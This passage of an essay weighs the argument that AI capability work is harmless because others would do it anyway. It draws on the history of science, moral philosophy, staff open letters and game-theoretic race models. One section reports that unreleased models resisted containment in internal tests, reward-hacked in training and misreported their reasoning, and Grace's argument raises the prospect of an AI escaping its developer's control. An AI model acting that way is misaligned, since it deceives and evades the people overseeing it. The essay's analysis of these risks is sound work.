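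We can't use lists like these to calculate how often discoveries have a second discoverer, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Merton's cases also include scientists who unknowingly repeated what somebody else had done years before, so a second discovery doesn't always come soon after the first. A three-year gap may look small in a history of science, but in AI it covers several generations of models.

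Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to estimate how often independent discovery happens, and finds that it is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and less common for the rest. This gives some support to the irrelevance argument in its most important case, an improvement whose value everyone can see, because many groups will be pursuing it. There is less support in the case of an idea whose importance nobody has recognised, and such an idea could turn out to be the next transformer.

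### How quickly AI developers copy one another

AI developers often match each other's advances within months. OpenAI released a preview of o1, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on mathematics and programming tests, and published the model and a description of its training. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models, which anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models overall. That estimate is now more than a year old, and it leaves out any lead a company has in unreleased models.

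These figures measure how long it takes to copy a success that everyone can see. OpenAI's release of o1 showed its rivals that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense. OpenAI kept the details secret, but it said it had used reinforcement learning, and it published charts in which performance rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. A rival that knows an approach works can commit staff and chips to it with much less risk of wasting them. It can also test the finished product to see how far behind it is.

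To measure how replaceable o1 was, we would need to know when somebody else would have built such a model without having seen it. DeepSeek might have been close, since it had published a reinforcement-learning method for mathematical models in February 2024. But the four-month gap is also consistent with a much longer wait if OpenAI had not shown that the approach worked. Rivals would probably have taken at least as long without a demonstration as they did with one, so copying times are better treated as a minimum. They also suggest that a company can delay its rivals by not releasing a model it has already built, because the rivals then lack proof that the approach works.

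### The graphite measurements of 1940

Around the start of the Second World War, physicists working on uranium had to decide whether to publish their results, and historians have since been able to examine what each side knew. Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to get physicists to agree to withhold their findings. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that if splitting uranium released neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible, and that physicists might have to stop publishing such work. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered the same suggestion with "Nuts!" but agreed in March to delay the Columbia group's papers.

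Joliot's team refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees. They also expected to lose credit and funding if somebody else published first, and wrongly believed that laboratories everywhere were working on the question. Only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. The French results of April 1939 prompted scientists in Britain, Germany and perhaps the Soviet Union to alert their governments. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a history from the US Department of Energy, the attempt at self-censorship largely collapsed with Joliot's refusal.

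The dispute came up again a year later over graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, then had second thoughts and asked Fermi to keep it secret, and Fermi did.

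That summer another physicist, Gregory Breit, persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the sensitive ones privately and proposed to publish them later with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit for being first. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help.

Weart thought publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own later experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. On this account, withholding one figure kept them working with heavy water instead of carbon for years.

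Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They reanalysed Walther Bothe's January 1941 experiment. Bothe measured neutron absorption in the purest graphite available in quantity in Germany, subtracted what he thought its impurities contributed, and arrived at 7.5 millibarns for carbon (a millibarn is a unit for how readily atoms absorb neutrons). His figure had a margin of error of 1 millibarn, and a colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. The true value for carbon is about 3.2. Like Fermi, Bothe had used an inaccurate value for how carbon scatters neutrons. He also had not known that his graphite contained boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly.

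His practical conclusion was nevertheless correct, according to Park and colleagues. With the errors removed, the German graphite still absorbed nearly twice as much as the graphite that National Carbon later made for the first American reactor. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, reported the boron impurity in April 1941. When the German army reviewed the project in February 1942, it knew about the impurity but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible. In January 1940, Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke, the best raw material for pure graphite, and it needed the coke it had for steel. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite. They succeeded because they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania and gave its processing the highest priority in the war economy.

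Publishing Fermi's figure would also have told the Germans less than it seems. He had measured 3.0 millibarns, probably through errors that happened to bring him close to the true value, and Werner Heisenberg had already predicted the same figure in 1939. A published measurement might have led Bothe to suspect his sample, but Hanle explained the problem about a year after Fermi's measurement. By then the German project's obstacle was a lack of coke pure enough to make better graphite. If Park and colleagues are right, withholding the figure left the Germans confused for about a year about a route that they could not have followed far. No one can be sure how the army would have reacted to an encouraging result in 1940, before the war turned against Germany.

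Withholding research can also alert rivals that it exists. Two associates of the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov published a discovery about uranium in an American journal in June 1940, and nobody in the United States responded. The American physicist Herbert York later wrote that this silence helped convince the Russians that there was a large secret project.

### The dispute over human feedback

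AI safety researchers have had a similar argument about their own field. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, where he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model on people's preferences between its answers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he defended the work against the charge that it had sped up dangerous AI. He argued that others would have developed RLHF once it became commercially important, and that having it early let safety researchers move on to harder problems.

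In a footnote he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent and brought powerful AI closer by "a few days". The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days. He placed himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI in that period, though not among the top ten, so if he is right, even an unusually influential researcher shifts the arrival of powerful AI by only days.

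Christiano's main critic in the comments thought the effect was much larger, because of ChatGPT. OpenAI had released it two months earlier, and it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that the release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

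They then estimated how far the release of ChatGPT had brought forward AGI. Christiano said one to four weeks, and the critic said eight to 16. The critic's figure was higher partly because he believed much of the new money would go directly towards AGI, and partly because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race drastically. Both estimates concern the decision to release a product, so neither measures the effect of RLHF alone.

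They also disagreed about who would have replaced Christiano's team. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman would obviously have done the same work or something equally good. The critic objected that Schulman was also concerned about safety and might have held back if persuaded that RLHF removed an obstacle to commercial use. The critic also claimed that Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory to set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT. But DeepMind had published Sparrow, a dialogue model trained with RLHF, in September 2022. In the terms used above, the critic was saying that there were fewer groups than it seemed and that they were not independent.

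A few weeks later Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened its users. The critic had read an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its behaviour as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF were commercially unworkable. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since earlier models without RLHF lacked some of its faults. Sydney was the closest thing to a natural experiment that anyone could offer, but its use as evidence depended on the outsider's guess being right.

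Another reader argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference, good or bad. Christiano replied in the comments that "Doing things sooner matters a lot" and that getting things done sooner is the main effect of most science and engineering.

That reply applies to harms as well as benefits. If having RLHF early helped safety research, then having its commercial effects early did harm, and the benefit and the harm each last only until someone else would have produced the method.

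Christiano accepted part of the case against him. He had expected follow-up techniques, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, to start working on models about 100 times smaller than they eventually needed. He thought the strongest argument against his impact was that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. RLHF later became standard across the industry, but that doesn't show how long the industry would have taken to develop it without him.

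### Overhang

Christiano also argued that part of any delay is temporary. If researchers avoid making AI more useful, people underestimate it for longer, and progress speeds up once they notice its potential. If developers hold back spending on large models, they can increase it faster later from a lower starting point. He believed these effects cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF. The unused potential that builds up is called an overhang. The usual example is a stock of chips that accumulates while developers are not training larger models.

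How much of a delay an overhang cancels depends on how much compute and efficiency grow during the delay. Suppose every developer stops training more capable models for a year. The table assumes that compute normally grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, and that developers can use everything they have accumulated as soon as the halt ends.

| What continues during the halt | Growth in potential effective compute | Share of the year recovered at once | Delay that remains |
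|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods both improve as before | 15x | 100% | None |
| Chips accumulate as before, methods stand still | 5x | 59% | 5 months |
| Chips accumulate at half the usual logarithmic rate, methods stand still | 2.2x | 30% | 8 months |
| Neither improves | 1x | 0% | 12 months |

The top row shows the case that opponents of a halt have in mind, and it probably understates what a halt would achieve. If a halt removes the prospect of selling better models, investors have less reason to pay for new data centres. Anyone who says that competition drives investment can't also assume that investment would continue unchanged without it. A halt would also stop some of the experiments that improve methods, especially the large ones that show the full value of an idea like the transformer.

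The bottom row is too optimistic. Companies would still need chips to run the models they already sell, chip designers would keep improving their products, and researchers could keep testing ideas in small experiments that are hard to prohibit. A short halt that everyone expects to end would reduce investment less than a long one. The middle rows seem most plausible to me, but nobody has observed a halt of this kind.

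The halt does not bring AGI forward in any of these cases. An overhang makes restraint harmful only if the jump afterwards does more damage than the extra months do good. Kaj Sotala made such a case in *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more*. He argued that safety researchers need to see how advanced AI works before they can make it safe, and that capability research will go more slowly now than it would later with more computing power. Delay could therefore produce a sudden spurt that leaves too little time to study the new systems. Christiano likewise expects most useful safety work to come when people can study systems that are close to being dangerous.

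One commenter replied to Sotala that this works only if hardware is holding AGI back. The commenter believed that existing chips could already run AGI and only the algorithms were missing. In that case a large overhang already exists, and faster capability research merely uses up time, as if every safety researcher had stopped work for a few years. Another reader gave made-up numbers for the choice: ten years to work on safety, with the kind of AI that becomes AGI available only for the last two, or six years with it available throughout. The ten years would be better if people can do most of Soares's serial research, in which each step has to wait for the one before, without the final kind of system, and the six years would be better if they can't.

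## Whether "someone else will do it anyway" justifies taking part

Even if others would soon supply whatever a cautious researcher withholds, the irrelevance argument still depends on its third premise, that nobody needs to avoid an act that makes no difference. Philosophers have debated this premise for half a century, using examples about voting, pollution and weapons. Its plausibility depends largely on whether "no difference" means no effect at all, an effect too small to notice, or a small chance of a large effect.

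### The bandits and the beans

The philosopher Jonathan Glover gave the best-known example in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each bandit eats one villager's meal. A week later they come back, worried that raiding is wrong. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so the bandits leave believing that none of them has harmed anyone, even though the villagers have lost as much as before.

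Under Glover's Principle of Divisibility, if it takes a hundred similar acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of that harm, even if its own effect is unnoticeable. A bandit who takes a hundredth of each of a hundred lunches has therefore taken the equivalent of a whole lunch. Glover applied the principle only to harms that come in degrees. An election is different, because a candidate who falls one vote short does not win part of the seat.

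Capability research can resemble the second raid. In Soares's toy example, safety work needs 25 years and AGI is 26 years away, leaving a year to spare. Suppose each contribution brings AGI four hours closer, roughly the effect of a year's work by one researcher in the hypothetical field of 1,000. About 2,200 contributions use up the spare year. If the field makes 3,000, every contributor can truthfully say that AGI would have come too early even without theirs.

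"Someone else will do it" is a different excuse, because a bandit who stays at home saves a hundred beans unless a replacement eats them. Glover also considered what would happen if people came to believe that such excuses work. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes on his paper, people would use bad arguments about their own insignificance to rationalise terrible behaviour. One remedy he discussed was to keep the idea secret from most people.

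Fairness may also matter. Glover distinguished someone who stops helping to push a car, which makes the others work harder, from someone who doesn't vote, which burdens nobody. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) objects that people who care about fairness think it is bad not to do one's part even when this burdens nobody. On this view, if many researchers gave up well-paid work to slow AI down, one who took such work and enjoyed the extra safety would be treating them unfairly, even if the slowdown lasted just as long.

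### Harm that people do together

Derek Parfit gave another answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Neither person made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. The people who do the harm are the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, the victim would not have suffered it.

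This fits a race in which several companies independently build the same dangerous system, because each company does build it. It fits less well when one person does the work and a replacement is only available to do it. If a researcher takes a job and the runner-up goes elsewhere, the runner-up has done nothing harmful, so it is unclear which acts belong to the set.

Some philosophers think one person's refusal is worth nothing if others are certain to go ahead. The blog post *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) defends this view on behalf of consequentialism, the theory that acts are right or wrong only because of their results. The post argues that if everyone else will cause the harm whatever one person does, refusing to join is futile and the others are at fault. It sees a real problem for consequentialism only where each person follows the theory correctly and together they still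 bring about something bad.

Capability research could meet that condition. Suppose ten equally qualified researchers would all prefer that nobody did a certain job, but each would take it because otherwise one of the others would. "Someone else will do it" is then true only because they all accept the irrelevance argument, and the job would stay unfilled if all ten rejected that argument.

### One chance in 25

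Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argued that people who say their act makes no difference have usually overlooked a small chance that it makes a large difference. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, and orders another crate each time he has sold 25. One purchase will probably have no effect on how many chickens the farms raise, but it has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, then, each purchase adds 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken to the butcher's orders. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating it, a consequentialist will say that the customer shouldn't buy it.

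If a butcher orders a crate of T chickens after every T sales, each customer has a 1 in T chance of affecting T chickens, so the expected effect of a purchase is one chicken, whatever the size of the crate. More generally, if n people act and together do harm B and good g, the expected net value of one act is (g − B)/n, which is negative whenever the total harm exceeds the total good.

Kagan shows that a purchase makes a difference only when the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and that every customer's purchase then makes a difference, not just the 25th customer's. If 67 people buy chickens in a day, the butcher orders two crates, and he would have ordered two if any one of the 67 had stayed away. A customer who doesn't know the total still has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

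By contrast, a customer who has proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens does no expected harm by buying a 67th. Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to this purchase unless it encourages other people to buy chickens. He therefore grants the third premise of the irrelevance argument, but only for people who know that their act will change nothing.

AI researchers don't know how long before AGI the necessary safety work will be finished. Suppose the margin is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten years. A contribution that brings AGI four hours closer then has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making the safety work finish too late. If that would kill 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths is about 365,000. I made up these inputs, and a delay would also postpone any good AGI might do. But an effect that is tiny as a share of AI progress can still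 be enormous compared with anything else one person does. The figure also assumes that nobody else would have made the same contribution.

### Objections to the expected-value argument

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argued against Kagan and others who rely on expected consequences. Supply chains contain buffers, such as spare stock and goods that shops throw away, which can absorb a change in one person's purchases. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) summarises the point: someone who learns about these buffers may be far more confident than the averages suggest that a purchase won't reach the threshold for triggering an order. If the chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens is 1 in 2,500 rather than 1 in 25, the expected effect falls from one chicken to a hundredth of one.

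A researcher could similarly dismiss the 1 in 22,000 chance if they had good evidence that the safety work would finish decades late, or decades early, whatever anyone did, but hardly anyone has such evidence. The objection does show that a researcher can't assume the effect of one contribution equals the total harm divided by the number of contributors.

The philosopher Julia Nefsky challenged a different part of Kagan's argument. Kagan had adapted an example from Parfit in which 1,000 people each control one switch on a torture machine. Each switch adds too little current for the victim to feel the change, but together they cause agony. Kagan argued that this description contradicts itself. With no switches on, the victim says he is not in pain. If adding one more switch never changed how he felt, he would have to give the same answer with one switch on, then with two, and so on up to 1,000,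 when he is in agony. At least one switch must therefore change how he feels. Each person then has some chance of controlling such a switch, so the expected-value argument applies again.

Nefsky replied in 2011 that this doesn't follow, because the boundary between being in pain and not being in pain is vague. The victim's answer must change somewhere, but near the boundary he might describe the same feeling differently on different occasions. If she is right, people can do great harm together even though no single act has any chance of making it worse. Nefsky calls this the Problem of Collective Harm.

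*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) defends the consequentialist view that, in such cases, either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected effect of contributing is always much the same. *What Is the Point of Helping?* sides with Nefsky. It discusses Parfit's case in which many people could each give a little water to a group of wounded men. One person's water, shared among them all, relieves nobody's thirst, but if nobody gives any, the men go on suffering. Some philosophers accept that no individual has a reason to contribute in such a case.

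Nefsky thinks an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as the result might still not happen because too few people act. On this view, researchers have a reason to hold back while a slowdown is possible but uncertain. They lose that reason if the slowdown is certain or impossible.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*, described a case much closer to a job offer from an AI company. George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming the children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist says the research will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will certainly go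 to another young chemist, who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal. The older chemist wants George to take the job partly because of this rival's zeal.

The older chemist combines the irrelevance argument with the ceding-ground argument. A consequentialist who believes him will conclude that George should accept, since his family will be better off and the weapons will probably arrive more slowly. How much George should rely on the prediction that someone else will take the post depends on how much harm each of them would do. If the rival would do 100 units of harm and George only 60, refusing does less expected harm only if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that the post would stay empty without him. The benefit to George's family raises that threshold.

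Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity. The reasoning makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do themselves, which Williams called negative responsibility. George would have to set aside one of his deepest convictions whenever other people's plans meant that acting on it would lead to a worse outcome. Williams objected that this separates people from the convictions that make their actions their own. A defender of integrity can therefore argue that George may refuse the job even if his refusal means the weapons arrive sooner.

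Williams thought other considerations could sometimes outweigh integrity. In a companion example, a traveller named Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one of them himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should. A researcher who appeals to integrity therefore still has to consider whether refusing would make a catastrophe more likely.

Someone concerned about complicity would ask what George would be contributing to, even if it would happen without him. Some philosophers say that customers of companies that do wrong are complicit because they knowingly join in the wrongdoing. Katz finds it difficult to see a purchase as joining a group action, and argues instead that it contributes causally to the harm, even when so many others contribute that it makes no difference. George's contribution would be much more direct, since he would be doing the research himself. This gives him a reason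 to refuse, but not necessarily a decisive one. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, whose account of complicity Katz builds on, allow that cooperating with wrongdoers can be justified if it prevents something worse.

### How far a capability researcher resembles George

A safety-minded researcher with an offer from a frontier company may hear much the same argument as George, but George's laboratory has one vacancy, whereas frontier companies compete for every leading researcher they can attract. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that such people are in extremely short supply and that competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Companies would have little reason to pay so much if the next candidate were just as good. Taking the job may not keep a keener rival out either, because the company can hire both. A junior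 applicant competing for a fixed number of places is in a position closer to George's.

The work also differs in purpose, since George's laboratory exists to develop weapons, while AI has many peaceful uses. A person's objection from integrity or complicity is weaker than George's if they think developing AI faster is only slightly riskier, and stronger if they agree with Soares that AGI built without understanding will kill everyone.

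George reduces the harm by being less zealous than his rival, but a company would probably notice if a researcher it had hired to advance capabilities worked slowly on purpose. A worried researcher is more likely to do good from the inside by influencing the company's decisions, which the irrelevance argument doesn't cover. George's refusal can't change his rival's mind, because the rival has no scruples, but many of a capability researcher's colleagues share the worry, so a refusal might influence them.

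### How one refusal can lead to others

Kagan left the effects of a purchase on other people out of his calculations, but said that they are often significant and may be decisive. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in the 1970s how large such effects can be. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must join a collective action before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will go first.

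Suppose ten researchers at a company are deciding whether to refuse to work on a training run they consider dangerous. The table shows how many people end up refusing, with and without an 11th colleague who refuses whatever the others do.

| Thresholds of the ten researchers | Refusals without the 11th colleague | Refusals with the 11th colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 | 11 |
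| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 for everyone | 0 | 1 |

The groups in the first two rows differ only in that one person needs four others to refuse first, instead of three. Without the 11th colleague, that difference stops the refusals at three. The 11th colleague's refusal makes four, so the two researchers with a threshold of four also refuse, and the rest follow. In the third row, everyone is fairly willing to join, but nobody will go first or second, so a single refusal has no further effect.

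Nobody knows their colleagues' thresholds exactly. If the 11th colleague sees a 1 in 20 chance of being in the second row, and otherwise expects nobody to follow, refusing leads to an expected 1.35 refusals, counting their own. This is Kagan's argument applied to refusing instead of buying, and Budolfson's objection also applies. Someone with good reason to think their colleagues are nowhere near a threshold should expect nobody to follow.

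In the model, people can also see what others have done. A researcher who quietly declines a job offer withholds some labour but gives nobody else a reason to do the same. An open letter can show what people think before anyone has to risk a career. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed one for this purpose earlier in 2026, calling for limits on military AI. They accused the US government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, and wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*).

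### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

"Pacing the Frontier", the largest public statement by AI company staff, appeared on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories at launch, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. By the next day it had more than 1,200, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies also endorsed the letter, as Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

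The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They said that society might need more time to deal with new risks, but that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also quotes their view that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier together.

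The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. The letter didn't commit them to refusing any work, so signing it was much easier than turning down a job or a project, especially once senior executives had signed. We can't infer from 1,324 signatures that that many people would stop work if enough others did. But the letter did make it harder to believe that everyone at the frontier wants to go as fast as possible.

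The number of people willing to speak publicly had grown considerably. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter in 2024, six of them anonymously, asking for more freedom to criticise their companies over AI risk. The two letters made different requests, so the increase doesn't measure how much opinion had changed.

There is some evidence that staff have influenced company policy. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had publicly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Researchers and other employees say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the speed at which its technology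 is advancing ultimately drives its positions. Political opposition to AI and a series of safety incidents had also given executives other reasons to change course. The companies' most sought-after researchers plausibly had some influence, but nobody has shown how much, and none of these changes directly slowed capability work.

A public resignation can win colleagues' support without leading them to quit. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and attacked its safety practices, several colleagues endorsed his concerns but were still working there when Curi described the episode. In early October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign that OpenAI would tolerate only so much dissent. Staff who see the firings the same way may wait for more colleagues to speak up before they do.

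### Staff concerns in November 2026

By November, some people inside the companies wanted to go much further than the letter. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests, researchers had found these models difficult or impossible to contain. The models had also become better at cheating to earn rewards in training, and some gave misleading accounts of their reasoning. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

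Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies. This would restrain deployment, but it wouldn't necessarily slow capability work, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and said that the company might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

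Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a wider tension between worried workers and managers who want to keep their companies' place in the race. Since the sources were anonymous, outsiders can't tell what share of the staff agrees with them or how many would refuse to work on a new model.

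It is also unclear how much their concerns have affected what the companies do. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to improve security. Staff pressure may have contributed to both decisions, but so may the year's security incidents, which preceded several of the companies' pauses. If a group of researchers refused to work on a particular training run, that would test their influence more directly, because the company would have to replace them, change its plans or go ahead without them.

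## When competing companies do better by racing and when by slowing down

The premise of the ceding-ground argument is that rivals will keep going even if a careful actor stops. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but said "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, infer from these answers that each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

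If so, a rival that ignores one company's restraint might still stop under other conditions. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps identify those conditions.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two companies compete for a market worth 6. If both race or both slow down, they share it equally. If only one races, it takes everything. Whenever at least one races, there is a chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

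If the chance of disaster is 1 in 3, a company that races alone has an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 = 4, and two companies that both race have an expected payoff of 3 × 2/3 = 2 each. Each pair in the table lists the company's own payoff first, then its rival's.

| Disaster risk 1 in 3 | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

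In a prisoner's dilemma between two companies, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. For example, racing might earn a company 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both slowed down.

If the chance of disaster is 2 in 3, the payoffs from racing halve.

| Disaster risk 2 in 3 | Rival slows down | Rival races |
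|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Company races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. A company still does better by racing if its rival races, but it now does better by slowing down if its rival slows down. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability q, it can expect 3q from slowing down and 1 + q from racing, so slowing down is better if q is more than a half.

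So it is true without qualification that rivals will not stop only in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, whether they stop depends on what they expect of each other, and a company that keeps hearing its rivals say that nobody will stop has good reason to race. In both games, however, a company that slows down while its rival races gets nothing, whereas if it also raced it would get 2 in the prisoner's dilemma or 1 in the stag hunt.

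With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster exceeds one half. But the companies may disagree about the risk. A company that believes it is 1 in 3 will race whatever its rival does. If the rival believes the risk is 2 in 3 but knows what the first company thinks, it will race too. One optimistic company is therefore enough to start a race, and both will lose from it if the pessimistic company is right.

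### Grace's case against the arms-race comparison

Supporters of racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *The case for racing*, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reconstructs it, treats racing as the dominant strategy for both sides. *Against racing to AGI* replies that racing increases the risks, that its benefits may be smaller than supporters think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

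Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made a related argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She observed that people who fear a machine that could seize control of the world sometimes try to build another one sooner, which would take control without destroying the world. She thought that trying to avoid building such machines was an equally basic response, at least while nobody knows how dangerous they are.

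Her argument against the prisoner's dilemma is that a company may gain nothing by coming first. In an ordinary arms race one side can win, but Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, if the leading company loses control of what it has built. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) wrote that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly". She accepts that companies say they are racing and behave as if they were. Their behaviour shows what they believe about the prize, but they could be wrong.

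Small changes to the game can make slowing down a company's better choice whatever its rival does. So far, a company that lost the race got nothing, the same as in a disaster. Suppose instead that second place in a world without a disaster is worth 2, and that a second racer increases the risk of disaster from 2 in 3 to 5 in 6. Against a rival that races, slowing down is now worth 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 and racing is worth 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. Against a rival that slows down, slowing down is still better, by 3 to 2.

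A forum post, *The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, credits Grace with the point and contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where it says the prisoner's dilemma does apply. The post is right that the existence of a race doesn't show that racing is in anyone's interest. But companies act on the payoffs they believe they face. A company that puts the risk at 1 in 20 still has the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if Grace is right.

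### How much safety the winner gives up

In these games a company either races or slows down. Real companies can also race while taking more or fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled that choice as follows:

1. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum, μ. This is how fast it could build the first powerful AI if it took no precautions.
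2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1.
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The losers' precautions make no difference.

If a team wins without a disaster, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. With enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and with enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins.

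Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, consider the case where all the teams know each other's capabilities. The winner's safety level then equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so the leader chooses safety of 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The second team could draw level only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2. Losing is worth (1 − 0.5) × 0.4, also 0.2, so the second team has no reason to try. If the leader were any safer, the second team would gain by overtaking it. With safety at 0.4, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent, even though the leader never comes close to losing.

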